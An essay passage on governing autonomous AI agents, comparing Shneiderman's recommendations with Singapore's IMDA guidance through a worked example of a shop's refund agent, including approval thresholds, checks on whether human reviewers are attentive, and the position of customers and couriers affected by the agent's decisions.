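A company that gives an agent more autonomy because people rarely reject its proposals could therefore be mistaking its staff's inattention for the agent's reliability. It could tell the two apart by planting errors among the proposals and seeing whether staff catch them, as it could with the clerks who check payments. Without some such test, applying the consensus's idea of earned autonomy could remove human approval where it has been working worst.

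### One refund under both proposals

Suppose a shop buys a customer-service agent from a software company. A customer reports that a parcel never arrived, and the agent proposes a refund of £300. The table applies Shneiderman's recommendations and Singapore's guidance to that refund.

| Question | Shneiderman | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether it needs approval? | He names nobody, but the shop's managers could, with advice from a review board | The shop's leaders set limits, and its product team turns them into checkpoints |
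| Who approves it? | He names nobody | An employee with the training and knowledge to judge refunds |
| Who reviews the record? | The shop's review board and an outside auditor | The shop, which checks its approvers as well as the agent |
| Who can change the rule? | The shop's managers, under pressure from regulators, auditors and insurers | The shop, using the developer's evidence about the agent's reliability |

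Singapore's guidance is more useful when the refund is being decided, because it leads the shop to name an approver. Shneiderman's recommendations matter more if the shop has a bad rule and doesn't want to change it, because they involve people from outside the shop.

IMDA lists payments as irreversible, which suggests that a person should approve every refund. But it also describes an arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The approval calculation can supply that amount. If 2% of refunds are wrong, an employee catches 80% of the mistakes and each review costs £2, a review is worthwhile when 0.02 × 0.8 × the refund amount is more than £2, so when the refund is above £125. The £300 refund would go to an employee, and a £20 one would not. This calculation ignores the cost of wrongly blocking good refunds, which would raise the threshold.

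A dishonest customer who learned of the threshold could make several claims for £120. The test for unusual behaviour might catch this if the software compares claims over time. The shop could also hold each refund for a day, which would let staff cancel a mistake but make honest customers wait.

The rule can change in less obvious ways than a new threshold. IMDA suggests that giving an agent more autonomy may require a full governance review, while a small change to its instructions may need only a light one. But telling a refund agent to "keep customers happy" could cost the shop more than raising the threshold to £200. The shop should test how even a small edit affects refunds, then choose the kind of review based on the result.

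### What customers and outsiders can do

A wrongly refused refund may not trigger any of IMDA's tests, because the agent makes no payment and the shop can reverse the decision later. The refusal might count as high-stakes if the shop legally owes the money, but the agent would have to recognise that. Otherwise, the customer has to complain. IMDA recommends telling users what the agent may decide and giving them a person to contact if they are dissatisfied. Like the right to be heard in European law, this helps only people who object.

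The courier has even less say. If the agent records that they lost the parcel, the courier may lose work without having used the agent or learned of its decision. Shneiderman's 2021 slides, *Human-Centered AI*, name researchers, developers, business leaders, policy makers and users as the people with a stake in AI, and the courier is none of these. His recommendations also give civil society a role. He cites the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that got large companies to reduce racial and gender bias in their facial recognition products within two years. Such a group is unlikely to take up one courier's dispute over a parcel.

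Falco and colleagues want risk assessments to cover everyone a system might affect and to include feedback from them, though they note that such feedback is not current practice. Replies to Shneiderman in Issues in Science and Technology's *Maintaining Control Over AI* (2021) would involve people earlier. One recommends a formal assessment before an organisation uses a system that affects people's opportunities, with public reports so that outsiders can judge it. Another wants users and other affected people to take part in the design. Couriers consulted during design could have asked for a chance to respond before the agent blamed them. The Singapore consensus asks developers to make agents' decisions understandable to the outsiders they affect, but gives those outsiders no part in choosing the rules. It also acknowledges that following all ten principles would not rule out harm to people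 who have nothing to do with an agent.

Some disagreements have an obvious judge. If the shop's finance and customer-service departments want different thresholds, its leaders can choose. If an auditor and the shop disagree about whether it followed a rule, the industry board that Falco and colleagues propose could decide. The board would have more difficulty settling a customer's complaint that the rule itself is unfair, since its job is to judge compliance.

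The software company and the shop may also disagree about when the agent is ready to work with fewer approvals. Under the consensus, the developer judges this from performance data and the deployer matches oversight to its own risks, but the document does not specify whose view prevails. The shop should have the final word on adding approvals, because it answers to the customer and knows its own losses. It can write this into its contract, although a small shop may have to accept the software company's terms.

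Agents can also conflict with each other. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks them to protect revenue. Inside one shop, whoever coordinates the agents can refer the conflict to a manager, but neither Singapore's guidance nor Shneiderman's list gives a rule for choosing between the customer's satisfaction and the shop's revenue. If the customer also uses an agent, two agents with different owners may negotiate the refund, and nobody coordinates both. Each owner could set a point at which a person takes over, so that the customer and a shop employee deal with each other directly.
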